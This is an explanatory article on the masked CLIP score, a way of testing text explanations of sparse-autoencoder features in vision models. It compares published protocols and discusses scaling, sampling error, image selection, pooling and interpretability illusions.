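# Scoring explanations of visual features with CLIP similarity on activation-masked images

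## Features, explanations and CLIP

The masked CLIP score is an automatic test for descriptions of what happens inside a vision model. Such a model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers as it processes an image. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, try to describe what makes each number go up, such as dog faces or red brick. Another AI model usually writes the description, and some descriptions are wrong. To catch the wrong ones, researchers collect the images on which the number is highest and blank out the parts of each image where it is zero. CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 for matching images with text, then measures how well the remaining parts fit the description.

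### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a single neuron or a learned direction (a weighted combination of neurons) inside a model. It has a measurable activation for any image. The model that contains the features is the subject model.

Single neurons often make poor features because they respond to unrelated things. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2024) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) shows another neuron that fires for objects from cellphones to rulers. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which models learn to represent more concepts than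 they have neurons. Each concept is then a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns, so no short text describes such a neuron well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the subject model's activations in order to pull these patterns apart. It takes the activation vector $z$ from one layer, at one position in the image, and rewrites it as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues train,

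$$f(z)=\mathrm{TopK}(zW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat z=f(z)W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $z$ into 8,192 numbers. TopK keeps the 25 largest and sets the rest to zero (it is unrelated to the top-k images described below). The decoder then rebuilds an approximation $\hat z$ of the original vector. Each of the 8,192 numbers is the activation of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training on the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet brings $\hat z$ closer to $z$. Because TopK keeps only 25 numbers at each position, the SAE does best if each feature represents something that recurs across many images. An older design, which Pach and colleagues describe, has no fixed limit on the number of active features and instead adds a penalty on the sum of the activations to the reconstruction error.

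One feature that Ferrando and colleagues found this way appears to respond to thin, tangled branches, sometimes with blossoms or berries on them.

The training objective does not refer to human concepts, so it is an open question how many SAE features are as tidy as that. Pach and colleagues scored features by how similar the images that activate them are to one another. In the layers of CLIP that they examined, the best raw neuron scored 0.01. With the plainer of their two SAE designs, the best feature of an SAE no wider than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. In a study with 1,000 questions, people shown two sets of images agreed with the score 79% of the time about which set was more unified. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) are less confident. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, they compared common measures of SAE quality, including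 this one, with a test of how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its explanation. The measures did not correlate with one another or with the test. An explanation may therefore score badly because the feature is still a mixture, rather than because the text is wrong.

### From top images to a sentence

An SAE delivers thousands of features without names. The usual way to name one is to look at the images that activate it most.

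Many vision models cut an image into a grid of square patches and compute a vector for each patch, so a feature has a separate activation at every patch. These activations form the feature's activation map. On a photograph of a bird in a tree, the map of a branch feature should be high along the twigs and zero on the bird. The map has 576 values per image in Zhang and colleagues' set-up. Ferrando and colleagues study two models, Gemma 3, where it has 4,096 values, and InternVL3, where it has 256.

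Researchers typically rank images by averaging the map over its patches. The top-k images are the k images in a dataset with the highest averages. Zhang and colleagues take the top 5 out of 46,684, and Ferrando and colleagues also use five. An explainer, a model that takes images and writes text, then receives these images with the active regions marked in one of two ways. An activation mask converts the map to binary values and blanks out the inactive patches, while a heatmap overlays the map in colour on the full image.

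Zhang and colleagues use masks, and their explainer, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, is about nine times the size of the subject model. They prompt it to describe only the highlighted regions, to be brief, and to reply that it cannot produce a description if it finds no meaningful pattern. A smaller language model then shortens the reply, so that a sentence about a feature that activates on train tracks becomes "Train tracks". Ferrando and colleagues ask for one clear sentence and tell the explainer to favour a more general interpretation. Such wording can make explanations broader or narrower, so differences in scores across papers may partly reflect the prompts. The basic method is still in use. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), every set of image explanations in the benchmark starts from top-ranked images with an overlay of the active patches.

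The method went wrong for the branch feature, which the explainer described as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Ferrando and colleagues also tried a method that uses no top-k images. They gave the subject model a blank white image, added the feature's direction to its activations at every position, and asked the language model attached to it what the picture showed. It answered "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", with no mention of a bird. They call the error in the first description contextual bias, meaning that the text names something that often accompanies the feature's true trigger. The second description is also a model's output, and there is no ground truth to check it against. But birds do sit on branches, so an explainer that receives five pictures of birds in trees could easily make this mistake.

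A person looking at the five images and both texts would probably notice the bird within a minute. But Zhang and colleagues train an SAE with 131,072 features. At a minute each, checking every feature once would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, for one layer of one model. They computed scores for a subset of 5,000 features and had two experts check each of 60 explanations.

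### Two ways an explanation can fail

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a good explanation should tell a reader which inputs activate a feature strongly and which do not. An explanation can therefore fail by leaving out things that activate the feature or by including things that don't. Their example uses a neuron that responds to pets, with a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

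| Explanation | Share of the activating images that the text fits (recall) | Share of the images the text fits that activate the neuron (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

The explanation "dog" leaves out the cat, which activates the neuron, while "animal" also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not. Both "animal" and "pet" fit all three activating images, so someone who looks only at those images will find them equally good. Any test restricted to top-k images, including the masked CLIP score, has the same problem because it uses no images that could show that an explanation is too broad.

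The bird sentence fails in both ways. It is too narrow as a condition on whole images, because it excludes every branch without a bird. When applied to individual patches, it also covers the bird itself, where the feature should be inactive. "Plant" would have the opposite problem from "dog", because it fits every image of a branch but also many images of lawns.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

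Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector with the same number of entries (512 in the ViT-B/32 version that Zhang and colleagues use for scoring). The cosine similarity of the picture and the text is the dot product of their vectors after both are scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

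The training is contrastive, which means that CLIP learns from comparisons between matching and mismatched pairs. Each step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768, and computes the cosine of every image with every caption. That makes about a billion cosines, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. For each image, the loss treats the captions in the batch as the options in a multiple-choice question, and it is low when the true caption receives most of the probability. It does the same for each caption, with the images as options, and averages the two results. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor called the temperature, the loss is

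$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

A low loss means that CLIP matches each image in the batch to the right caption and each caption to the right image, but it does not make the cosine a calibrated measure of whether a caption is true. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with its image while a wrong one has 0.25, the right caption is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. The ratio is the same for cosines of 0.20 and 0.15. Adding the same constant to every cosine in the batch leaves the loss unchanged, so training gives no fixed meaning to a value such as 0.25. A cosine becomes informative when compared with another, such as that of a different text with the same image.

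The loss also has no term for whether each part of a caption is true. "Bird perched on a branch" can score highest for an image because of the branch alone, if no other caption in the batch mentions one.

### From captioning metric to interpretability

CLIP similarity first became a metric in image captioning. Researchers had mostly graded machine-written captions by comparing them with captions that people wrote for the same image. These reference captions are expensive to collect, and metrics that count shared words give low scores to good captions that use different ones. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) needs no references. It takes the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the candidate caption, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by 2.5. The multiplication only makes the scale easier to read. The observed cosines ran from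 roughly 0 to 0.4, so the scores ran from about 0 to 1, although the formal maximum is 2.5. The score doesn't include an estimate of its own reliability, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proposes a way to add one.

There is good evidence for CLIPScore on captions that plainly describe what a photograph shows. Its rank correlation with the 17,000 expert ratings in Flickr8K-Expert was 0.51, against 0.45 for SPICE, an established metric that uses human-written reference captions. Because CLIP might have memorised the test pictures, Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on 250 personal photographs that had never been posted online. Given two captions for each photograph, CLIPScore agreed with the majority of human judges 86% of the time. It did much worse on news photographs, where captions name people and occasions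 that cannot be confirmed from the picture. It matched the human preference in 65% of those cases, compared with 93% for METEOR, another reference-based metric. Hessel and colleagues advise against using CLIPScore for news.

Explanations of visual features are mostly literal descriptions, which is the favourable case for CLIP. CLIP also avoids a limitation of earlier interpretability work. Network Dissection (2017) measured the overlap between a neuron's activations and concepts in a dataset with pixel-level labels, so it could only test concepts that had been labelled. An explainer may write anything, and CLIP accepts any text without needing labels. It is also fast. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, scoring five images for each of the 131,072 features of Zhang and colleagues would take under three hours.

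Zhang and colleagues accordingly reported CLIP similarity for their explanations, and Ferrando and colleagues followed them. Explaining a feature is not quite the same as captioning, because a caption describes one whole picture, while a feature may be active on only a few patches in each of many pictures. The masked CLIP score therefore blanks the inactive patches and averages over the top-k images. The human ratings that support CLIPScore were of captions for intact images, so they do not establish that CLIP similarity works equally well when only a few patches are visible.

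## How the masked CLIP score is computed

Computing a masked CLIP score takes six steps. The first four select and prepare the images, and only the last two use CLIP. Published protocols differ at several of these steps, and papers do not always describe them fully.

### The procedure

Let $f_{ij}(I)$ be the activation of feature $i$ at patch $j$ of image $I$, and let $P$ be the number of patches in an image.

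1. Run the subject model on every image in a dataset and record $f_{ij}(I)$ for every patch.
2. Pool these values into one number per image. The usual choice is the mean, $a_i(I)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}f_{ij}(I)$, which favours images where the feature is active over a large area.
3. Rank the images by $a_i(I)$ and keep the $k$ highest. This set of top-k images is $T_i$.
4. Build the activation mask $M_i(I)$ for each image in $T_i$. It is 1 at patches where $f_{ij}(I)>0$ and 0 at all others. Enlarge it from the patch grid to the size of the image, and blank out every pixel where it is 0. The masked image is $I\odot M_i(I)$.
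5. Pass each masked image through CLIP's image encoder $v$, and the explanation $e_i$ through CLIP's text encoder $t$.
6. Take the cosine of the text vector with each of the $k$ image vectors, and average the results.

The masked CLIP score of feature $i$ is therefore

$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{I\in T_i}\cos\big(t(e_i),\,v(I\odot M_i(I))\big).$$

A paper's headline figure is usually the mean of $s_i$ over hundreds or thousands of features.

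Suppose the five masked images for the branch feature have cosines of 0.24, 0.22, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.14 with its explanation, "thin, tangled branches". The score is their mean, 0.200. Without the last image, it would be 0.215. Five cosines of exactly 0.200 would also give a score of 0.200, so the individual values are worth keeping. One low cosine may come from an odd image or a bad mask, while five middling ones are more likely to reflect the text.

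Averaging the five image vectors first and then taking a single cosine with the text gives a different number. The mean of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and the cosine divides by that length. If the five images in the example had a cosine of 0.6 with one another, their mean would have a length of $\sqrt{0.68}$, or about 0.82, and the result would be 0.24 instead of 0.20. Averaging first doesn't change which of two explanations of the same feature scores higher, because the length is the same for both, but it can change the order of different features, because it raises the score most where the images are least alike.

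Masking also makes the score slower to compute. CLIP needs to process an intact image only once, even if it is a top image for many features, so the dataset that Zhang and colleagues use requires at most 46,684 image vectors. Each masked image is specific to one feature, so 131,072 features with five images each require 655,360 vectors, about 14 times as many. With or without masking, testing a second explanation of the same feature takes almost no extra computation, since only the text vector is new.

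Some features are active on fewer than $k$ images in the dataset. The remaining places in $T_i$ then go to images whose mask is 0 everywhere, so CLIP receives blank pictures. It is safer to average only over the images where the feature is active, or to leave the feature out and report how many were excluded.

### The protocol of Zhang and colleagues

The subject model is LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which answers questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the question. Zhang and colleagues attach their SAE to the 25th layer of the language model, so their features are numbers that the language model computes at the positions of the image patches, not features of the vision encoder. They trained the SAE on about 779,000 examples from LLaVA-NeXT's fine-tuning data.

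The 46,684 pictures come partly from the same training data and partly from other datasets such as COCO. The ranking uses only the 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches that covers the whole picture, not the enlarged sections that LLaVA-NeXT can also process to pick up detail.

Storing every activation would take about 3.5 trillion numbers (46,684 images × 576 patches × 131,072 features). The SAE leaves 256 features active at each patch, so only those activations are stored, about 6.9 billion in total.

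LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, shortens the explanations. Its instructions include an example of a long description that attributes a neuron's activity to Honda vehicles or the Honda logo. The shortened version is "Honda vehicles", which omits the logo, so shortening can change the claim as well as the wording.

Zhang and colleagues need the short phrase for their IoU test. A detector, Grounding DINO, searches the image for anything that matches the phrase, and a segmentation model, SAM, outlines whatever is detected. The IoU score is the overlap between these outlines and the activation mask, divided by their union.

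The CLIP score uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and the same five images per feature, and the reported value is the mean over 5,000 features. The random-image baseline replaces the five images with five random ones from the collection, and this is repeated 30 times.

Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the average CLIP score includes features that the explainer could not describe. If it excludes them, the average covers only the features that were easy enough for the explainer to describe. If it includes them, CLIP compared some images with the words "Unable to produce descriptions".

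### Did Zhang and colleagues mask the images for CLIP?

Zhang and colleagues state that they mask the images they give the explainer. For the CLIP score, they write only that they calculate the cosine "between the interpretations and the image". They don't mention a mask there, and two details of their experiments suggest that CLIP received whole images.

Zhang and colleagues ran an additional experiment on InstructBLIP-7B, which compresses each image into 32 vectors that do not correspond to squares of the picture. They report a CLIP score for this model but no IoU score, citing the small number of vectors. The IoU test needs an activation mask, and if they had no usable mask for that test, they presumably had none for the CLIP score either.

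The other detail is the random-image baseline. Most features are inactive on a random image, so masking it would leave little or nothing visible. The baseline could consist of almost entirely black images, but it would be strange for the paper not to mention that. Neither detail is conclusive, but whole images seem more likely than masked ones.

It is also unclear whether they scored the full explanation or the shortened phrase. Their appendix describes the shortening immediately before the CLIP calculation, which suggests that CLIP received the short phrase. But the caption of the shortening prompt gives its purpose as grounding and segmentation, which are steps of the IoU test. The choice affects the score because "Train tracks" and a full sentence about what a feature activates on have different vectors. Anyone reproducing their numbers can check both points in their public code.

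### The protocol of Ferrando and colleagues

Ferrando and colleagues study features inside the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Gemma 3 uses a version of SigLIP, a 400-million-parameter encoder that, like CLIP, learned from pairs of images and texts. It works at 896 by 896 pixels, and Gemma's developers left it unchanged while they trained the language model. InternVL3-14B's encoder has 300 million parameters and works at 448 by 448 pixels, and its developers trained it jointly with the language model. Ferrando and colleagues train an SAE on a middle layer of each encoder, and another on a layer three quarters of the way through Gemma's. For each encoder, the explainer is the attached language model, which has 27 billion parameters for Gemma 3.

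They write the explanations from one set of images and score them on another, the 50,000 images of what they call the ImageNet test set. They rank the test images anew for each feature and take the top five. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, CLIP scores the same images that the explainer sees. Suppose a feature responds to French fries and all five top images happen to show them in a red carton. The explanation "red carton of fries" would then match every scored image, even if the feature does not respond to cartons. On new images, some of the fries would probably be on plates, so the explanation would fit less well. New images do not help against a coincidence found throughout ImageNet, such as birds appearing on branches.

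Ferrando and colleagues mask each image to keep only the patches where the feature's activation is above zero. They then compute a CLIP vector for each masked image and average the cosine similarities between these vectors and the explanation's CLIP vector. The supplement links to the CLIP version they used, OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is larger than ViT-B/32 and divides its input into patches 14 pixels wide instead of 32.

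Ferrando and colleagues' account of the masking is not entirely consistent. They describe the images as masked in the text, but the equation below it uses the symbol for the ordinary image. In the README of their code, they describe the CLIP script as measuring similarity between top-k images and explanations, again without mentioning a mask. The text is explicit, so they most likely did mask the images and simplified the notation.

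Ferrando and colleagues say this step follows Zhang and colleagues, whose description of it doesn't mention a mask. Ferrando and colleagues cite only that work for the CLIP score, though they also cite *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) for the IoU test. They may therefore have added the masking themselves.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues |
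|---|---|---|
| Location of the features | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, language model | Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, vision encoders |
| Explainer | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B |
| Patches per image | 576 | 4,096 (Gemma 3) and 256 (InternVL3) |
| Pooling | Mean | Mean, given as the typical choice |
| k | 5 | 5 |
| Images for scoring | The five that the explainer saw | The top five of 50,000 other images |
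| Masked for CLIP? | Not stated, probably not | Yes, according to the text |
| Text for CLIP | Full or shortened, not clear | The explanation |
| CLIP version | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| Scale | Cosine × 100 | Cosine |

### The three explanation methods that Ferrando and colleagues compare

Ferrando and colleagues mainly aim to compare ways of writing explanations, and they use the CLIP score as one of several tests of the results.

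The top-k method is the usual way of writing explanations from a feature's top images. Ferrando and colleagues try it with masks and with heatmaps. The two versions use nearly the same prompt, but the explainer is told to ignore the mask's pixelated look in one and the heatmap's green overlay in the other.

The steering method is the one that left the bird out of the branch description. It adds the feature's direction to the activations $z_j$ at every position $j$ of a blank white image:

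$$z_j\leftarrow z_j+\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}[i,:].$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}[i,:]$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. They used 500 validation features to help choose $\alpha$. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

Steering takes less compute than the top-k method because it needs no search through a dataset and processes one image per explanation instead of five. For Gemma 3, that is 4,096 image positions instead of 20,480, by the paper's way of counting.

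A blank image is an unusual input, however, and the language model may describe things that are in neither the image nor the feature. Ferrando and colleagues checked this by showing Gemma 3 the white image with no feature added. The 4 and 12 billion parameter versions correctly described a blank white space. The 27 billion parameter version, which is the explainer in their main experiments, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". A bird in one of this model's steering explanations may therefore have nothing to do with the feature.

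Steering-informed top-k combines the two methods. Ferrando and colleagues give the explainer the same five images and prompt as in the top-k method, but add the feature's direction to the encoder's activations for those images. For the branch feature, this produced "Flowering tree branch," which omits the bird mentioned in the top-k explanation.

CLIP compares all three explanations of a feature with the same five test images under the same masks, so any difference between their scores comes from the texts. This makes comparing the methods much more reliable than comparing scores from different papers.

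The results table gives CLIP scores in two columns, "Masks" and "Heatmaps". These labels refer to the images the explainer saw, not the images CLIP scored. The steering method, whose explainer sees no top images, has a single value across both columns. It would have two if the columns used different images for scoring.

The prompts also require the explainer to begin every description with "The highlighted element in the image is a". The explanations printed in the paper omit these words. Anyone who copies the prompt should remove this opening from the descriptions before scoring, because a shared opening probably makes the text vectors more alike and the scores harder to tell apart.

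### Three scales

Papers report this score on different scales. The invented example above has a mean cosine of 0.200. Ferrando and colleagues report plain cosines, so they would leave this number unchanged. Zhang and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100, which gives 20.0. Hessel and colleagues multiply it by 2.5 in the original CLIPScore, which gives 0.50.

When a paper does not state its scale, readers can usually infer it from the size of the scores. The cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed stayed below about 0.4, so a score of 20 must be on the times-100 scale, and a score of 0.6 is almost certainly on the times-2.5 scale. A score of 0.3 could be either a high plain cosine or a cosine of 0.12 multiplied by 2.5. Scales can also change within a paper. Zhang and colleagues give an IoU score of 0.20 for LLaVA-NeXT in one table and 26.67 for Qwen-2.5-VL in a later one. The later figure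 is presumably a percentage, because an IoU score cannot exceed 1.

Scores from two papers are not comparable just because they are on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 23.6 for their explanations and 18.2 for random images. Ferrando and colleagues report 0.190 for top-k explanations of Gemma 3 features with masks, which is 19.0 on the times-100 scale. The closeness of 19.0 to 18.2 does not show that these explanations are little better than chance, because the 18.2 comes from another version of CLIP, other images, other texts and probably no masks. Any of these differences can shift the whole range of cosines, so a comparison with chance requires a baseline from the same protocol.

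### Other measurements that use CLIP

Interpretability researchers also use CLIP in ways that are easy to confuse with the masked CLIP score, partly because they all produce a cosine similarity or something close to it.

Researchers can also use CLIP to choose the explanation. They compare each word in a fixed list with the images that activate the feature, and keep the word that fits best. This requires no explainer, but the label can only be as good as the list. The masked CLIP score is then a poor test of the label, because the label was chosen for its high CLIP similarity. With a list of 10,000 words, the best match will have a fairly high cosine similarity even when none of the words is right.

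A milder version of the problem arises when the score helps to select among finished explanations. To map the features of Gemma 3, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature's three explanations on each of their metrics and kept the one with the best total rank. This is a reasonable way to pick an explanation, but it biases the winner's CLIP score upwards, so the score is no longer an independent check.

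CLIP can also compare an explanation with a known answer. The output neurons of an image classifier have class names, so a researcher can give an explainer the top images of the "goldfinch" neuron and measure the CLIP similarity between its explanation and the word "goldfinch". These text-to-text cosines are not directly comparable to image-to-text cosines, because CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in different regions of its space (the modality gap). Two unrelated texts can easily have a higher cosine than a photograph and its correct caption, so a score of 0.7 between two labels may be unremarkable. Ferrando and colleagues also compare texts to measure how far the top-k and steering explanations of a feature agree, but they use a sentence-similarity model instead of CLIP. Inside most models there are no known answers, so this kind of test works only for a small and unusual group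 of neurons.

In the remaining use, which involves no text, a researcher passes a feature's top images through an image encoder such as CLIP's and measures how similar they are to one another. Pach and colleagues use a score of this kind to judge how unified a feature is. It describes the feature itself, so it stays the same whatever the explanation. A feature that responds only to French fries would score well even if the explainer had called it "bicycles", while the masked CLIP score should be low. If a feature responds to both cats and cars, its top images have little in common, but the explanation "cats and cars" may still get a respectable masked CLIP score because each image matches part of the text.

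## How many images to score, and which

Zhang et al. and Ferrando et al. both compute CLIP scores from only five images per feature. Using more images would make the score more precise, but how the images are chosen determines which errors in an explanation the score can detect.

### Sampling error with five images

The cosines in the five-image example (0.24, 0.22, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.14) have a mean of 0.200. The standard error estimates how far that mean would typically move if five other images of the same kind took their place. It is the standard deviation of the cosines $c_m$ divided by the square root of their number:

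$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{m=1}^{k}(c_m-\bar c)^2}=\frac{0.038}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 0.017.$$

With only five values, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.153 to 0.247. If the same explanation averages 0.180 on random images, the difference of 0.02 is only 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence for a single feature. The random-explanation baseline allows a somewhat more precise comparison because it scores both texts on the same five images. Taking the difference for each image removes the effect of an image that has a low cosine with every text.

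The spread of 0.038 is invented but probably realistic. Zhang and colleagues report a 99% confidence interval of ±0.01 on the times-100 scale for their random-image baseline, from 30 runs. Each run averages 25,000 cosines (5,000 features with five images each). If every feature got its own random images, that interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 for single cosines. A feature's top images resemble one another more than random images do, so their cosines may vary less.

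Averaging over 5,000 features reduces this error from 0.017 per feature to $0.017/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.0002, in the mean. The lead Zhang and colleagues report, 23.6 over 18.2, is therefore far too large to be chance, but averaging doesn't make any individual feature's score less uncertain.

Very small differences between methods also become significant. For Gemma 3 with masks, Ferrando and colleagues report a mean score of 0.193 for steering-informed top-k and 0.190 for top-k, and mark the difference as significant at the 5% level. Suppose they scored all 7,690 features that were ever active, and the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.02 across features. The gap of 0.003 would then be about 13 standard errors, yet the better method would win on only about 56% of the features. Papers should therefore report both the mean and the share of features on which one method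 beats another, or on which an explanation beats its baseline.

### What a larger k brings in

The standard error halves when k quadruples. In the example it would be about 0.009 with 20 images and 0.004 with 100. But images further down the ranking may show something else.

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. A feature that responds to Dalmatians can have at most about 50 matching images, so at k = 100, half of the sample shows other things, probably other dogs. Suppose "Dalmatian" has a cosine of 0.27 with pictures of Dalmatians and 0.18 with pictures of other dogs. Its score drops from 0.27 at k = 50 to 0.225 at k = 100, although neither the feature nor the text has changed. If "dog" has cosines of 0.24 and 0.23 with the same two groups, its score drops only from 0.24 to 0.235, so the vaguer explanation scores higher at k = 100.

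Whether that result is wrong depends on the activations. If the feature is fairly active on the other dogs, "Dalmatian" is an incomplete explanation and deserves a lower score. If the activations are close to zero, the extra images are irrelevant, but the plain average counts them the same in both cases.

The best k therefore depends on how common the trigger is, which is unknown until someone has explained the feature. A concept that occurs in a share $p$ of $N$ images has about $pN$ examples, and k should be well below that. Five is low enough for most concepts as common as an ImageNet class. A concept that appears once in 20,000 images has two or three examples in the validation set, so even five is too many. To judge individual features on a dataset of this size, a k of 10 to 20 seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the last image's activation is well above zero.

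### Pooling and weighting

Mean pooling averages activations over all patches, so the area of a response counts as much as its strength. For example, Gemma 3's encoder has 4,096 patches per image. A feature for clock faces might have an activation of 2 on 2,000 patches in a close-up of a station clock, a mean of 0.98, and 20 on 60 patches in a street scene with a wristwatch, a mean of 0.29. Mean pooling ranks the close-up first, while max pooling, which takes the highest value at any patch, ranks the street scene first by 20 to 2.

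Mean pooling thus suits features for textures, backgrounds and large objects. Max pooling finds small, intense responses, but a single stray patch can put an image at the top. The choice also affects how much of each image CLIP receives, since masking leaves about half of the close-up visible but only 1.5% of the street scene. That difference alone will probably lower the scores of correct explanations under max pooling. Ranking the images both ways is worthwhile for a sample of features. If the two sets of top images have little in common, the explanation may describe only one of them.

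Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) rank images differently in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They divide each image into coherent regions by grouping patches that are close together and that the model's attention links. They then multiply the feature's mean activation by the largest overlap between the feature's activation mask and any one region. In their example of three images for a rice feature, the image with the highest activation shows a shelf background of a similar colour, and the one with the lowest shows the rice most cleanly. The overlap term favours the clean image.

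Liao and colleagues use this ranking to choose images for describing a feature, where clean examples help. Using it for scoring would be risky because it removes the images that count against the explanation. For example, the explanation "rice" is at best incomplete if the feature responds most strongly to a shelf.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues describe weighting the five images. A weighted version would be

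$$s_i^{w}=\frac{\sum_{I\in T_i}a_i(I)\,\cos\big(t(e_i),v(I\odot M_i(I))\big)}{\sum_{I\in T_i}a_i(I)}.$$

Weighting the images by activation makes the choice of k less critical. If the mean activation is 10 on Dalmatians and 1 on the other dogs, "Dalmatian" scores 0.262 at k = 100 instead of 0.225. However, weighting also makes the score less precise. With five images whose activations are in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, the weighted mean is about as noisy as a plain mean of four images. If one activation is much larger than the rest, the score is close to the cosine of a single image.

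### Images the explainer has not seen

Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring an explanation on different images from those used to write it, to avoid overfitting. A rough calculation shows how easily an explainer can overfit to five images. Suppose the images that activate a feature vary in 50 incidental properties, such as being taken outdoors or including a person, and each property is present in half of the images. The chance that five images all share a given property is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, so on average one or two of the 50 properties will be shared by all five by chance.

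As with the red carton of fries, only new images can expose an explanation that mentions such a property. The calculation is only a guide, because real properties are not independent. By the same calculation, the chance that 20 images share a given property is about one in a million, so showing the explainer more images should also help.

Anyone with only one dataset can write the explanations from one half and rank the images in the other half for scoring. Each half has fewer examples of everything, so k must be smaller too. For example, splitting the ImageNet validation set leaves about 25 Dalmatians in each half. Removing near-duplicate photographs before the split also helps, because otherwise an explanation could be scored on a copy of an image used to write it.

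The explainer does not need a very large set of images. When Ferrando and colleagues wrote top-k explanations from subsets of different sizes, quality rose with size on all their metrics, but the gains shrank, especially beyond 15,000 images. Switching to steering-informed top-k helped more than adding images, most clearly on the tests with synthetic images.

The figure of 15,000 probably depends on the dataset. An even sample of 15,000 ImageNet images has 15 per class, three times the five that the explainer needs. Explanations of rarer concepts may keep improving with more images, but this would barely change an average over all features. The result also applies to the explainer's images, not those used for scoring. Enlarging the scoring set makes the top five more extreme, which can change the score even if the explanation stays the same, so explanations should be compared on the same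 scoring set.

### What the top images leave out

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of 50,000 images. A score with k = 5 uses five of the 500 active images and none of the 49,500 where the feature's activation is zero at every patch. The score therefore leaves out weaker activations and any evidence of what does not activate the feature.

A neuron's weaker activations can have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Network Dissection and similar later methods compared labelled concepts with only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) instead divided all of a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, from weakest to strongest. For each cluster, it searched for the logical combination of concepts, such as "water OR river", that overlapped most with the active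 regions. The best labels differed between clusters, and lowering the threshold made some categories of concept more common and others less common.

The weakest cluster was the least specific. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which applies the same algorithm, reports that this cluster's labels often combined colours and backgrounds, such as "Sky OR Blue", and were the same for most neurons. The weaker activations were still relevant to the network, since its predictions changed similarly for the narrow top range and for the other ranges.

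These were ordinary neurons in image classifiers. The effect may be smaller in a TopK SAE, which removes many weak activations, but an explanation of the five strongest images may still not hold for the other 495.

The top images can also suggest a concept that the feature does not represent. The best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), examined the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from any one dataset would have supported a confident explanation, but each dataset suggested a different one. The top sentences were about the meaning of songs in a set of questions from the website Quora, described historical events and began with dates in Wikipedia, and described people taking things out of coats and briefcases in a collection of novels.

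Annotators examined such sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activation space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so each has its own cluster at the far end of a direction. Oikarinen and colleagues say another cause is that the study looked only at highly activating inputs.

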